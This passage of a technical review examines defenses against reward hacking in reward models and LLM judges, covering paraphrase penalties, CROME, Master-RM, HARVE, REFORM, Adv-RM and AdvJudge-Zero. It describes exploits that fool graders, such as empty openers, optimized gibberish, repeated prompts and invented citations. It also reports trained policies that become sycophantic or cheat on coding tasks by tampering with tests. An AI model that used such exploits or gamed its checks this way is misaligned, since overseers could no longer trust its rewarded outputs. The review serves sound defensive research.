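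The other transformations aren't fully held-out families, though. Translation into Spanish and back is another way of paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues also tried different values of α on the suite's own transformations, noted that the best value varied by transformation, and settled on 10 overall, which suggests that suite results influenced the choice. With so few values to choose from, the resulting bias is probably small compared with a gain of nearly 40 points, but it could matter for differences of 2 or 3 points in the main table.

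In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) had less success with a similar penalty. They left paraphrasing out of their combined defense because it had added little robustness.

### The alignment test

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the penalty improves outputs. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned language model and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. In a second test, they fine-tuned the language model once on these top-scoring responses and then sampled a single response per prompt. Two language-model judges, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the results. Outputs obtained using the reward model with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using the standard one.

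This is evidence of practical value under light optimization. Best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the starting policy, by the formula given earlier. If exploits make up 1 in 1,000 of the policy's responses, 64 samples contain one only 6% of the time. The fine-tuned model was trained on the responses selected this way, so it had little chance to learn rarer exploits. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure and saw no substantial gain in quality. They ran no reinforcement learning, and they didn't vary the number of samples to see whether quality eventually declines.

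The size of the advantage also depends on the judge. Language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed by no more than three tokens in length. In the three settings they tested, the reward model with the penalty won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time according to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but 50%, 54% and 47% according to Qwen. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs, so the standard error is roughly 3 to 5 points, and the Qwen results are compatible with no advantage. Llama had also written the training paraphrases, so it is the less independent of the two judges.

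Wu and colleagues expected targeted attacks to do more damage but didn't run them, either before or after adding the penalty, so it is unknown how much of the protection would remain under such attacks.

### Training on changes that matter

Penalizing a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently only trains it to ignore irrelevant changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* proposes CROME, a method that also trains the model to detect changes in quality. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a preference pair with its original.

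These edits can change other things by accident. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, and the reward model could learn to reward length. CROME therefore takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the training data label the pair as a tie. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ].

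The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. The researchers keep only the new pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

The reWordBench data weren't public, so the CROME researchers rebuilt the suite from its description. Their results, which cover 23 transformations, can't be compared directly with those of Wu and colleagues. For their reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on rewritten items rose from 61.5% for the standard version to 69.8% with CROME. Average RewardBench accuracy also rose, from 79.1% to 85.5%. For a version that reads both answers together and picks one, accuracy on the rewritten items rose from 60.0% to 72.7%.

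Here the drop metric errs in the other direction, understating the improvement. For the Bradley-Terry models, the drop is 17.7 points for the standard version and 15.7 with CROME. These figures are approximate because each is the difference between two averages that weight items differently. With CROME, accuracy on rewritten items rose by more than 8 points, but the drop shrank by only about 2. Most of that increase accompanied better accuracy in general, which is welcome but is not the same as greater stability under rewording.

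CROME never trained on reWordBench's transformations, so its gain is not a simple case of fitting the test. But the researchers used the same benchmarks to compare several ways of constructing ties. Ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The construction that did best on reWordBench uses a language model to raise the worse answer to the quality of the better one while preserving its style. They also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, and caution that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Their main results use the unrelated questions, so they didn't simply choose the variant that scored highest on reWordBench.

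They tested CROME with best-of-n up to 32 samples, which is at most 2.5 nats, and trained no policy. In a comparison on RewardBench prompts with GPT-4 as judge, CROME's picks from 32 samples won 45% of the time and the standard model's 22%, with the rest tied. On harmful requests, though, both models picked more harmful responses as the number of samples grew from 2 to 32. The share rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME, so CROME slowed the increase but didn't stop it. Over the same range, the share of harmless requests that CROME's picks refused fell from 7.6% to 6.0%, so part of the change may be a general preference for answering. The accuracy figures from the rewriting suite don't show this trend, and the share of harmful responses was still rising at 32 samples, where the experiment ended.

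The researchers call it an empirical question whether CROME can handle superficial cues that differ drastically from those in its training data.

### Ignoring the wording and rewarding the wrong content

A reward model can be perfectly stable under rewording and still score answers badly. A model that gives every answer the same score is unaffected by paraphrasing. One that always scores the longer answer higher would keep its ranking under most of reWordBench's transformations, since they lengthen or shorten both answers about equally. The problem would show up in its accuracy only on items where the longer answer is worse.

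Many exploits also survive rewording. If a legal answer cites an invented authority, its paraphrase cites the same one. A penalty on score differences doesn't push either score down if both are equally high. The penalty could even make an exploit easier for the policy to find. If the reward model overrates one wording of a false claim because a human rater missed the error, the penalty pulls the scores of all paraphrases toward that high score. An exploit that depended on one improbable string then works in many wordings, and the policy is more likely to produce one of these than the original string alone. When the reward model overrates a wording for no reason that its training data support, the penalty should lower the score instead. Which effect dominates is an empirical question that accuracy on rewritten items doesn't settle.

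A reward model's scores can stay stable under rewording without tracking whether answers are correct. Testing whether they track correctness requires edits that change whether an answer is right but leave its style alone, and the model passes if its score changes. In *Reward Under Attack*, rewording moved the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, but one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, also kept its scores high when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question.

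## Training on known exploits and testing on families left out

Developers can also train a reward model directly on exploits, such as invented citations or answers with no content. This allows a cleaner test than rewording does, because developers can train on some attack families and test on others. In the published work, gains are large on exploits like those used in training. Gains on other families range from none to substantial, depending heavily on what counts as another family.

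### Empty answers and Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues trained the judge Master-RM on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 truncated answers labelled incorrect. A typical truncated answer contains only a statement that the solver must find the mode, median and average of some donations. The test used ten responses that don't occur in the training data. Four are symbols (a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon), three are English openers, and three are words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

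Averaged over five sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted these responses 0.1% of the time. The language model it was built from accepted them 12.6% of the time, and a judge trained from that same model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted them 1.1% of the time. Ordinary training therefore accounts for 11.5 points of the 12.5-point drop, and adding the truncated answers accounts for the remaining point.

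That point comes almost entirely from NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, because the judge without the defense already accepted almost none of the ten responses on the other four sets. The table averages the NaturalReasoning results by type of response.

| Type of response | Accepted without the truncated answers | Accepted by Master-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Four symbols | 6.4% | 1.0% |
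| Three English openers | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Three foreign words | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The defense removed about 85% of the false acceptances for symbols and 88% for English openers. This shows generalization to new items from one broad family, the least demanding of the levels described earlier. Although a colon looks nothing like a truncated sentence, all ten responses exploit the same weakness. The judge is supposed to compare a response's final answer with a reference answer, and none of the ten contains a final answer. A judge that learned to reject every response without one would pass the whole test and might still accept a complete solution with a wrong result. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying cues that appear late in a solution, such as phrases that announce self-checking. Those would make a better held-out family.

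Master-RM achieved this while still grading about as accurately as the judge without the defense, so it was not simply rejecting everything. Its Cohen's kappa with human graders, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge without the defense. On the harder part of VerifyBench, a benchmark for such judges, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 82.5%.

For policy training, the worst case matters more than the average over the ten responses. Master-RM's worst case was a lone colon, which it accepted on 2.9% of NaturalReasoning questions. Without the defense, the worst case was 11.5%. A policy gains little from a response that earns a reward 2.9% of the time unless its honest answers earn one even less often.

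Zhao and colleagues also looked for new phrases by searching 1.5 million short texts for close neighbors of the English openers. GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases, "Let's do this step by step," as a correct answer to 50% of grade-school math questions. They tried the new phrases only on GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether Master-RM rejects them. The next section covers a test of Master-RM against a pool of discovered exploits. Zhao and colleagues don't report training a policy with Master-RM as the judge.

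### Editing the reward head

RewardHackBench allows a stricter test because it sorts its 1,203 matched pairs into 13 categories. Eight categories cover law, policy and compliance and contain 784 pairs. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer as an exploit, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The faults include made-up sources, missing elements of a legal test, a reversed burden of proof and missing caveats. The other five categories contain 419 pairs from the existing benchmark LLMBar, in which the worse answers respond to a different prompt or hide errors in polished prose.

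HARVE, the defense that Liu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, involves no further training. It applies to reward models that compute a score as

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where h is the final hidden state, a vector that encodes the prompt and response, and w is the reward head, a fixed vector of weights. HARVE changes only w. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues target the three or four professional categories with the worst results on the training pairs. In each targeted category k, they take the pairs in which the exploit outscores the good answer, and compute

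v_k = average of ( h_exploit − h_good ), rescaled to length 1.

With P as the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new reward head is

w_new = w − α · P w.

Inside that space, the edit multiplies the weights by 1 − α. Outside it, nothing changes.

Suppose there is a single direction v with w · v = 0.5, and an exploit's hidden state equals the good answer's plus 3v + u, where u is perpendicular to v and w · u = −0.4. The exploit scores 3 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 points higher than the good answer. Setting α to 1 removes the first term, so the good answer leads by 0.4. Raising α to 1.25 makes the first term −0.375, so the good answer leads by 0.775.

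Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of eight reward models, and every value was above 1 (1.10 to 2.50). The edited models therefore penalize the features associated with exploits instead of just ignoring them, which could create new exploits. The edits targeted missing caveats in all eight models, so an edited model might overrate answers that add caveats everywhere, and a policy could learn to write them. The directions were also estimated from very little data. Each targeted category had about 20 training pairs, of which the reward model misranked nine on average and sometimes only three.

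### Results outside the targeted categories

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points in the targeted categories, but the equal-weight average of their published results for the individual reward models is 24.0 points. They also write that all eight models improved on the non-targeted categories, but in the same results three got worse there, and the average gain is 1.0 point.

This small average combines quite different results. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of test pairs, so we can work out the results for three groups within the non-targeted categories. The table gives the share of pairs where the good answer scored higher, again as a simple mean over the eight reward models.

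| Test pairs | Before | After | Change in points | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted professional categories | 62.3% | 86.2% | +24.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Other professional categories | 90.5% | 89.2% | −1.3 | 4 of 8 |
| Answers to a different prompt | 66.8% | 72.5% | +5.7 | 2 of 8 |
| Polished answers with errors | 79.8% | 78.7% | −1.1 | 4 of 8 |

The reward models already ranked nine in ten pairs in the other professional categories correctly, which left little room for improvement but doesn't explain a decline. The two models with the strongest edits lost the most on these categories. RM-Mistral, with α at 2.50, lost 5.9 points, and FsfairX, with α at 1.75, lost 4.4. The other six models changed by between −2.5 and +1.9 points. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if a strong edit penalizes features that good answers share with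 exploits.

Pairs that include an answer to a different prompt provide the best evidence of real protection. The edit used no such pairs, yet the average on them rose by 5.7 points, mostly because of gains in three reward models that had started near 50%.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same reward models on a mixture of the 157 training exploits and 785 general preference pairs. The models gained only 7.3 points in the targeted categories but also gained 2.2 points elsewhere, where all eight improved. A developer who looked only at the targeted categories would choose HARVE by a wide margin. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HARVE, though, because the fine-tuning data included examples from all eight professional categories, some of which count as non-targeted for HARVE.

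Liu and colleagues also report gains on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark of chat, code, math and safety questions. The mean gain in their detailed results is 5.3 points, and almost half of the total gain comes from RM-Mistral. RM-Bench isn't held out, because they considered its scores when choosing α. They didn't train a policy against the edited reward models, so the risk that these models reward excessive caveats remains untested.

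### Five kinds of training against several attacks

Tamber and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether training against one family of attacks protects against another, because they evaluated each of five training methods against several attacks that search for successful edits. Their main reward model has 3 billion parameters. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones, and attacked all 300 worse answers. An attack succeeds when the edited answer outscores the good one. They used only prompts that every reward model in the comparison ranked correctly before the attack, so all successes result from the edits.

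Three of the attacks alter the worse answer step by step:

- Character and word edits insert, delete, swap or duplicate characters and words at random.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's internal gradients to pick replacement tokens that should raise the score.
- Language-model-guided swaps replace words with alternatives that a separate language model finds plausible in context.

The search runs for up to 512 steps. At each step it scores 256 candidates and keeps the best 16, so it scores up to about 131,000 candidates per answer. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeds if the score increases at all.

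Training against character edits, gradient-guided swaps or inserted sentences uses a one-sided penalty. Write y′ for an altered copy of response y. The training loss becomes

preference loss + λ · max( 0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y) )².

The penalty applies only if the alteration raises the score, so the reward model can still give a garbled answer a lower score. The penalty in reWordBench is two-sided, meaning it discourages any difference between the two scores. A fourth method, embedding perturbation, slightly shifts the tokens' numerical representations in the direction that most increases the preference loss, then trains on the result. The fifth is a two-sided paraphrase penalty. The combined defense uses every method except the paraphrase penalty.

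The table gives the success rate of each searching attack at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in parentheses.

| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model-guided swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
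| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

The combined defense lowered attack success by about 31 points for each of the two search attacks it trained on. For language-model-guided swaps, which it didn't train on, success fell by only 2.3 points, from 298 of the 300 answers to 291. Judged by success rates, this is suite overfitting by a wide margin, even though each test attack is an adaptive search rather than a fixed set of exploits. Running a search against the defended model is therefore not a sufficient test if the search can make only the kinds of edit the defense trained on.

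Paraphrase training lowered the success of each of the three attacks by about 1 point or less. This is compatible with the gains that Wu and colleagues found on reWordBench, because that benchmark involves no search. Tamber and colleagues also considered only penalty weights that improved the loss on ordinary preference data, and a heavier penalty might have had more effect.

The inserted sentences were a much weaker attack. Without a defense, they raised the score of a good answer only 2.3% of the time. Training against them cut this to 0.03%, a 99% reduction but a drop of only 2.3 percentage points. Training against edits and swaps had little effect on this attack, and embedding perturbation at its weakest and strongest settings raised its success rate to about 4%.

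### Why success rates and steps disagree

The step counts in the last column make the defense look more useful than the success rates do. With the combined defense, language-model-guided swaps took an average of 83.1 steps, up 71% from 48.6. Part of that increase is an artifact, because Tamber and colleagues record a failed attack as 512 steps. Without the failures, the average is about 45 steps before the defense and 70 after it, which is still an increase of more than 50%.

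A success rate measures the share of answers that an attack can break within its step budget, regardless of how quickly it breaks them. For example, if three answers take 20, 50 and 100 steps to break and a defense doubles each number, an attack with a budget of 512 steps still breaks all three, so the defense appears worthless. With a budget of 60 steps, the same defense cuts the success rate from two in three to one in three.

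A small budget can therefore make a defense look much stronger than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this by attacking a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search engine, with character and word edits before and after training it on such edits.

| Search budget | Success before training | Success after training | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 scored candidates | 72.2% | 9.3% | 62.9 | 87% |
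| About 131,000 scored candidates | 99.7% | 78.0% | 21.7 | 22% |

Results from the smaller budget alone would make this training look like a nearly complete defense. A curve of success against budget would give a fuller picture than either row. The paper does not compare budgets for reward models, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Which measure matters more depends on the threat. An additional 25 steps won't deter someone who can easily query the reward model. The extra steps may matter more for a policy in training, if they make the exploit less probable. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to probability, because character edits produce gibberish within a few steps, while language-model-guided swaps tend to leave readable text. So the combined defense helped least against the attack whose results look most like text a policy might write.

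The 97% success rate may overstate the danger, because nobody checked whether the edited answers were still worse. Swapping enough words can change what an answer says. In one published example, the original answer explained how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, it included remarks that such content was illegal and not allowed. The edited answer is incoherent and far from a good refusal, but it may deserve part of its higher score. A reference judge could remove such cases from the count. This problem doesn't arise with character edits that produce gibberish.

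### Stronger training and ordinary data

Training can achieve more than the medium settings in the table show. At the strongest setting, training on gradient-guided swaps alone reduced the success rate of language-model-guided swaps to 89.7%, with an average of 140 steps. This is better than the combined defense at medium strength. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from an average of 63.3% to 62.8% on two preference benchmarks. The paper gives no attack results for the combined defense at its strongest setting, which might have done better still.

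Skywork-Reward-V2-3B, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, did equally well without any known adversarial training. Language-model-guided swaps succeeded against it 89.7% of the time and took 180 steps on average. Against the 8-billion-parameter model from the same series, they succeeded more often (93.7%) and took fewer steps (118), so neither more data nor a larger model guarantees robustness. The 4-point difference in success rate between the two models is larger than the 2.3 points that the combined defense gained on the same attack. A fair test of a defense must therefore use the same base model and preference data with and without the defense, as the comparisons in the table do.

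### Policies trained on the hardened models

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with reinforcement learning, some using undefended reward models and others using reward models with the combined defense. In the larger experiment, the policy and the reward model each had 8 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts and rated each pair of answers on a scale from −2 to 2.

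Policies trained on the hardened reward models won about 46% of the comparisons and lost between 39% and 43%, with the rest tied. The average advantage was 0.07 points at the lower of two KL penalties and 0.10 at the higher one. These differences are statistically significant but modest. The policies trained on hardened models also drifted less from their starting point.

Better ordinary accuracy could explain part of the advantage. At medium strength, the hardened reward model scored 67.8% on the preference benchmarks, against 66.9% for the undefended one. At high strength, it scored 67.1%, nearly the same as the undefended model, and its loss on ordinary preference data was slightly worse. Policies trained on it still did just as well, which suggests that robustness itself helped.

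However, the policies trained on the undefended reward model didn't collapse either. They beat the original language model by 55.5% to 39.2% at the lower KL penalty. The comparison covers only finished policies, so it can't show whether the hardened models delayed the point at which more training starts to lower quality. The attack results come from the 3-billion-parameter reward model, so we have no direct measure of how well the 8-billion-parameter ones resist attacks. The experiment supports using hardened reward models, but it doesn't show which attack results predicted the benefit.

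### Letting a reward model guide the search for its own failures

The defenses so far start from exploits that a person has named or described. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced, uses the reward model's own scores to find them. To generate exploits, it first trains a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that this model tends to write bad answers. At each position, it takes the k most probable next tokens and picks the one that maximizes

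r(x, text so far plus the token) + α · log π⁻(token),

where π⁻ is the language model with reversed preferences. The first term steers the answer toward a high score, and the second keeps the text fluent. REFORM also does the opposite, steering a well-aligned language model toward good answers with low scores. It keeps the generated answers that the reward model ranks wrongly and trains a new reward model on the original data plus these corrections.

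Pathmanathan and Huang run the search on only 5% of the training pairs. This increases the Anthropic Helpful-Harmless training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. RRM, an earlier augmentation method they use for comparison, expands the same dataset to 340,296 pairs.

For the test, a language model altered answers in four ways that were not used to build the training data. It padded answers with extra words, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, but the reward model became slightly more vulnerable to one of the four changes, capitalization.

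Robustness here means a smaller drop in accuracy, which can also happen because the reward model is less accurate on unchanged answers. That accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. By the formula for ε in the previous section, these losses alone would shrink the drop by about 4% and 9%, so most of the improvement must have another source.

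These results look better than those for HARVE or the combined defense on families left out, but the test was easier because it applied fixed changes without a search. It is also less clear how new the four families are, because a search that maximizes score may well produce padded or repetitive answers. Pathmanathan and Huang note that their method finds failures without identifying the reasons for them. To treat repetition as a held-out family, a tester would need to remove any repetition from the generated training data.

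The guidance also helped less with exploits than with good answers that receive low scores. REFORM regularly found such answers, while random edits and prompts based on listed attributes rarely did. But REFORM was only about as effective as these simpler methods at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the ones a policy would exploit.

In the main experiments, Pathmanathan and Huang test the repaired reward model on the four fixed changes but don't repeat the guided search against it. A second search would show whether the first had found all the easy-to-find failures or only some of them. They also use the repaired model to train policies, both with reinforcement learning and with a method that learns from preference pairs ranked by the reward model. The policies' harmfulness ratings were equal to or slightly better than those with the original reward model. The reinforcement learning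 run stopped early, so it put limited pressure on the repaired model. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness.

### Drawing the boundary between families

The conclusion about a defense can change with the definition of a family. If we group Master-RM's ten test responses by appearance, symbols are a new family and the defense generalizes well. If we group them by the mistake they cause, all ten belong to one family, so the test leaves no family out. The second grouping is more informative because a policy can freely vary an exploit's appearance as long as the reward model keeps making the same mistake. To apply it, a tester can state in one sentence the rule the reward model would need to learn to reject every exploit in a family. If that rule also covers the training exploits, the family isn't new.

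Such judgments can be wrong, but researchers can check them with transfer experiments. They train a reward model on family A alone, then measure how much the success rates of families A and B fall. If B's rate falls as much as A's, the two behave as one family for that reward model. In the experiments by Tamber and colleagues, strong training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success of character edits from 93.3% to 30.3%, almost as much as strong training on character edits themselves, which cut it to 29.7%. This happened even though the attacks look like separate families, since character edits scramble letters and gradient-guided swaps replace tokens. Character edits would therefore be a weak held-out test for a reward model trained on gradient-guided swaps.

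Transfer was weaker in the other direction, as strong training on character edits only reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 70.0%. The pattern also didn't hold for the retriever, where strong training on gradient-guided swaps barely affected character edits, which still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Testers should measure transfer on the kind of model they intend to defend.

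The held-out family also needs to succeed reasonably often before the defense is applied, and the inserted sentences, at 2.3%, did not. An attack that succeeds within a few steps may stay near 100% even if the defense makes it considerably harder, so the tester then needs to count the steps to success or test at several attack budgets.

Exploit families can share a source as well as a mechanism. GPT-5-mini wrote the exploits in all eight professional categories of RewardHackBench, so a reward model trained on one category could improve on another by recognizing traces of GPT-5-mini's rewriting. Testing on exploits from a different writer would rule this out. The gain on answers to a different prompt is more convincing because the LLMBar pairs come from another source. Liu and colleagues also compared their exploit directions in the hidden states with a direction that separates long, elaborate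 answers from short ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.40, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Two categories that both rely on elaborate presentation may therefore overlap even if one concerns citations and the other burdens of proof.

A single held-out family can be unusually easy or hard, so a better design leaves out each family in turn. With four families, the developer trains four defenses, each on three families, and tests each on the family it left out. The single-method rows in the table above show nearly the reverse, with defenses trained on one family and tested on the others. The combined defense leaves out only language-model-guided swaps. Training it took about nine hours on four H100 processors, so a full rotation over four families would take about 36 hours on the same hardware, plus the time for the attacks. A rotation over the eight professional categories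 would take little compute for HARVE because it requires no gradient training.

Each exploit family should count as one observation when estimating how a defense will do on an unfamiliar family. HARVE changed scores on the two groups of LLMBar pairs by +5.7 and −1.1 points. Thousands more pairs of each kind would make both figures more precise, but would barely help predict HARVE's effect on a third kind of exploit.

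## New attacks aimed at the defended reward model

An adaptive attack uses the defended reward model's scores to guide its search, so it can move past the exploits that a defense has patched. Suppose a reward model overrates both empty openers and answers that only repeat the question, and a developer trains it to reject the openers. On a test suite made up mostly of openers, the defense looks almost complete. A search that starts with openers gets low scores, drops them after a few attempts and continues until it finds answers that repeat the question. Before the patch, high scores for openers could have kept the search from finding the second exploit.

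A successful attack proves that an exploit exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a different search or a larger budget might have found it. How strongly a failed attack supports a claim of robustness therefore depends on which exploits the search could have found.

Systems that do well on fixed tests often fail against new attacks aimed at them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2 gave random gibberish low scores but scored optimized gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

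### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which attacks a reward model, retrains it on the exploits and attacks it again. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. No person tells it which answers are bad, so a second reward model takes over that role. Write r₁ for the target's score, r₂ for the second model's score and T(x) for the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers. An answer that the target scores above T(x) earns the attacker

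r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), with λ usually greater than 1,

and any other answer earns less. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target considers better than average and the second model considers terrible.

Disagreement between reward models does not always indicate low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a controlled setting, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the reference score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger. They therefore keep only answers with far more disagreement than ordinary answers show.

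They then attacked three leading reward models. An attack counted as a success if the target model scored the attacker's answer higher than an ordinary answer, but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Target | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
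| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Contains gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

Four raters judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them, so the 83% and 79% success rates have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The same raters found that two weaker attacks succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as was useful. A developer who had run only these two attacks would have thought the same three models were much safer.

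The choice of judge matters just as much. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model would have looked like a failure with Llama 405B as the reference. Part of the gap may come from a strict rule requiring a language-model judge to prefer the ordinary answer regardless of which answer came first. Exploits can also fool the judge.

The exploits barely transferred between targets. Some transferred weakly in cases involving the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. A suite of exploits collected from one reward model is therefore a poor test of another.

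### Retraining until the attack fails

To build the defense, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 exploits to the original preference data. Each exploit is the rejected answer in a pair, and the preferred answer is an ordinary one with an above-average score. They train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset, then attack the new model. They stop after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeds.

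This stopping rule provides little information about other attacks, because the attacker's reward steers it away from some exploits. Suppose λ is 2, and both reward models give a flattering but false answer a score of 3. That answer earns the attacker 3 − (2 × 3) = −3. An answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 earns 1 − (2 × −2) = 5. The attacker will learn to write the second answer, although a policy trained against the target would learn to write the first. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss answers that every reward model overrates. Such answers may be common, since reward models trained on similar human preferences can learn the same mistakes.

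The rule also uses one search for both training and testing. Each round produces new exploits, but they are still of the kind this search tends to find, so the defense can overfit to the search much as it can to a suite. The combined defense of Tamber and colleagues had this problem. They also note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's retrained models against standard attacks. Even rerunning the synonym attack would have provided some evidence.

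In the controlled setting, training on about 1,000 exploits gave the best policies, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacker's answers are not very diverse. Wrong labels are a less likely cause, since the reference reward confirmed 99% of the attacks on training prompts. If the attacker has converged on repeating the prompt, examples beyond the first thousand add little new information but still give that one pattern more weight in training.

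### A small benchmark gain and a large training gain

The retrained reward model scored 83.99% on RewardBench, compared with 83.29% for the conventional one. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on Chat Hard and fell by 1.1 on Chat. The overall gain of 0.7 points isn't independent evidence, because Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to select checkpoints.

The difference was much larger in policy training. Policies were trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each reward model, and language models judged their answers to 128 held-out prompts. With the retrained reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. Training was also more stable than with the average of several reward models or with a reward model trained on random answers from other prompts. In the controlled setting, the best reference reward during training was only slightly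 higher than with conventional training, so the defense mainly delayed overoptimization.

RewardBench scores therefore reflected little of a real improvement. This is the opposite of score inflation, and a reason not to reject a defense just because its benchmark score barely changes.

The improvement tripled the compute needed for training. A conventional run takes 224 A100 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours.

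*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reran Adv-RM as a baseline for its own method. It measured three kinds of exploitation: sycophancy (here, abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and cheating on coding tasks by tampering with tests or hardcoding their answers. It also retrained a reward model on exploits from the Hacker, a different attacker that seeks high scores while evading a detector. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

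| Policy | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Undefended reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Undefended, with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in cheating. This protection is substantial, but much of the exploitation remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the blind spot described above, since two reward models trained on the same data share the same biases and don't disagree about sycophantic answers. Their own method, which reduces the reward when the detector flags a suspected exploit, lowered sycophancy to 36.4%. Researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so the remaining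 exploitation under Adv-RM could be somewhat overstated.

### A large pool of strings that fool judges

The strongest evidence for training on discovered exploits comes from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), which studies judges that compare a response with a reference answer and reply yes or no. Its search collects short strings that a language model is likely to write in place of a solution, and keeps those that change a judge's "no" to a "yes". A policy could plausibly produce such strings by chance, unlike the improbable ones that gradient-based attacks find.

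The search covered six general-purpose judges and four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of prompts had at least one string in the pool that fooled the judge. The ten phrases that Zhao and colleagues had used to test their judge Master-RM succeeded on an average of 54% to 72% of prompts on three of the datasets and 97% on the fourth, GSM8K. Much of the gap may come from the larger number of strings, because an attack on a prompt counts as successful if any one string works. For Llama-3.3-70B on competition mathematics, all 936 discovered strings together fooled the judge on 99.9% of prompts. The ten most widely effective of them fooled it on 61.5%, less than the 68.0% for the ten older phrases.

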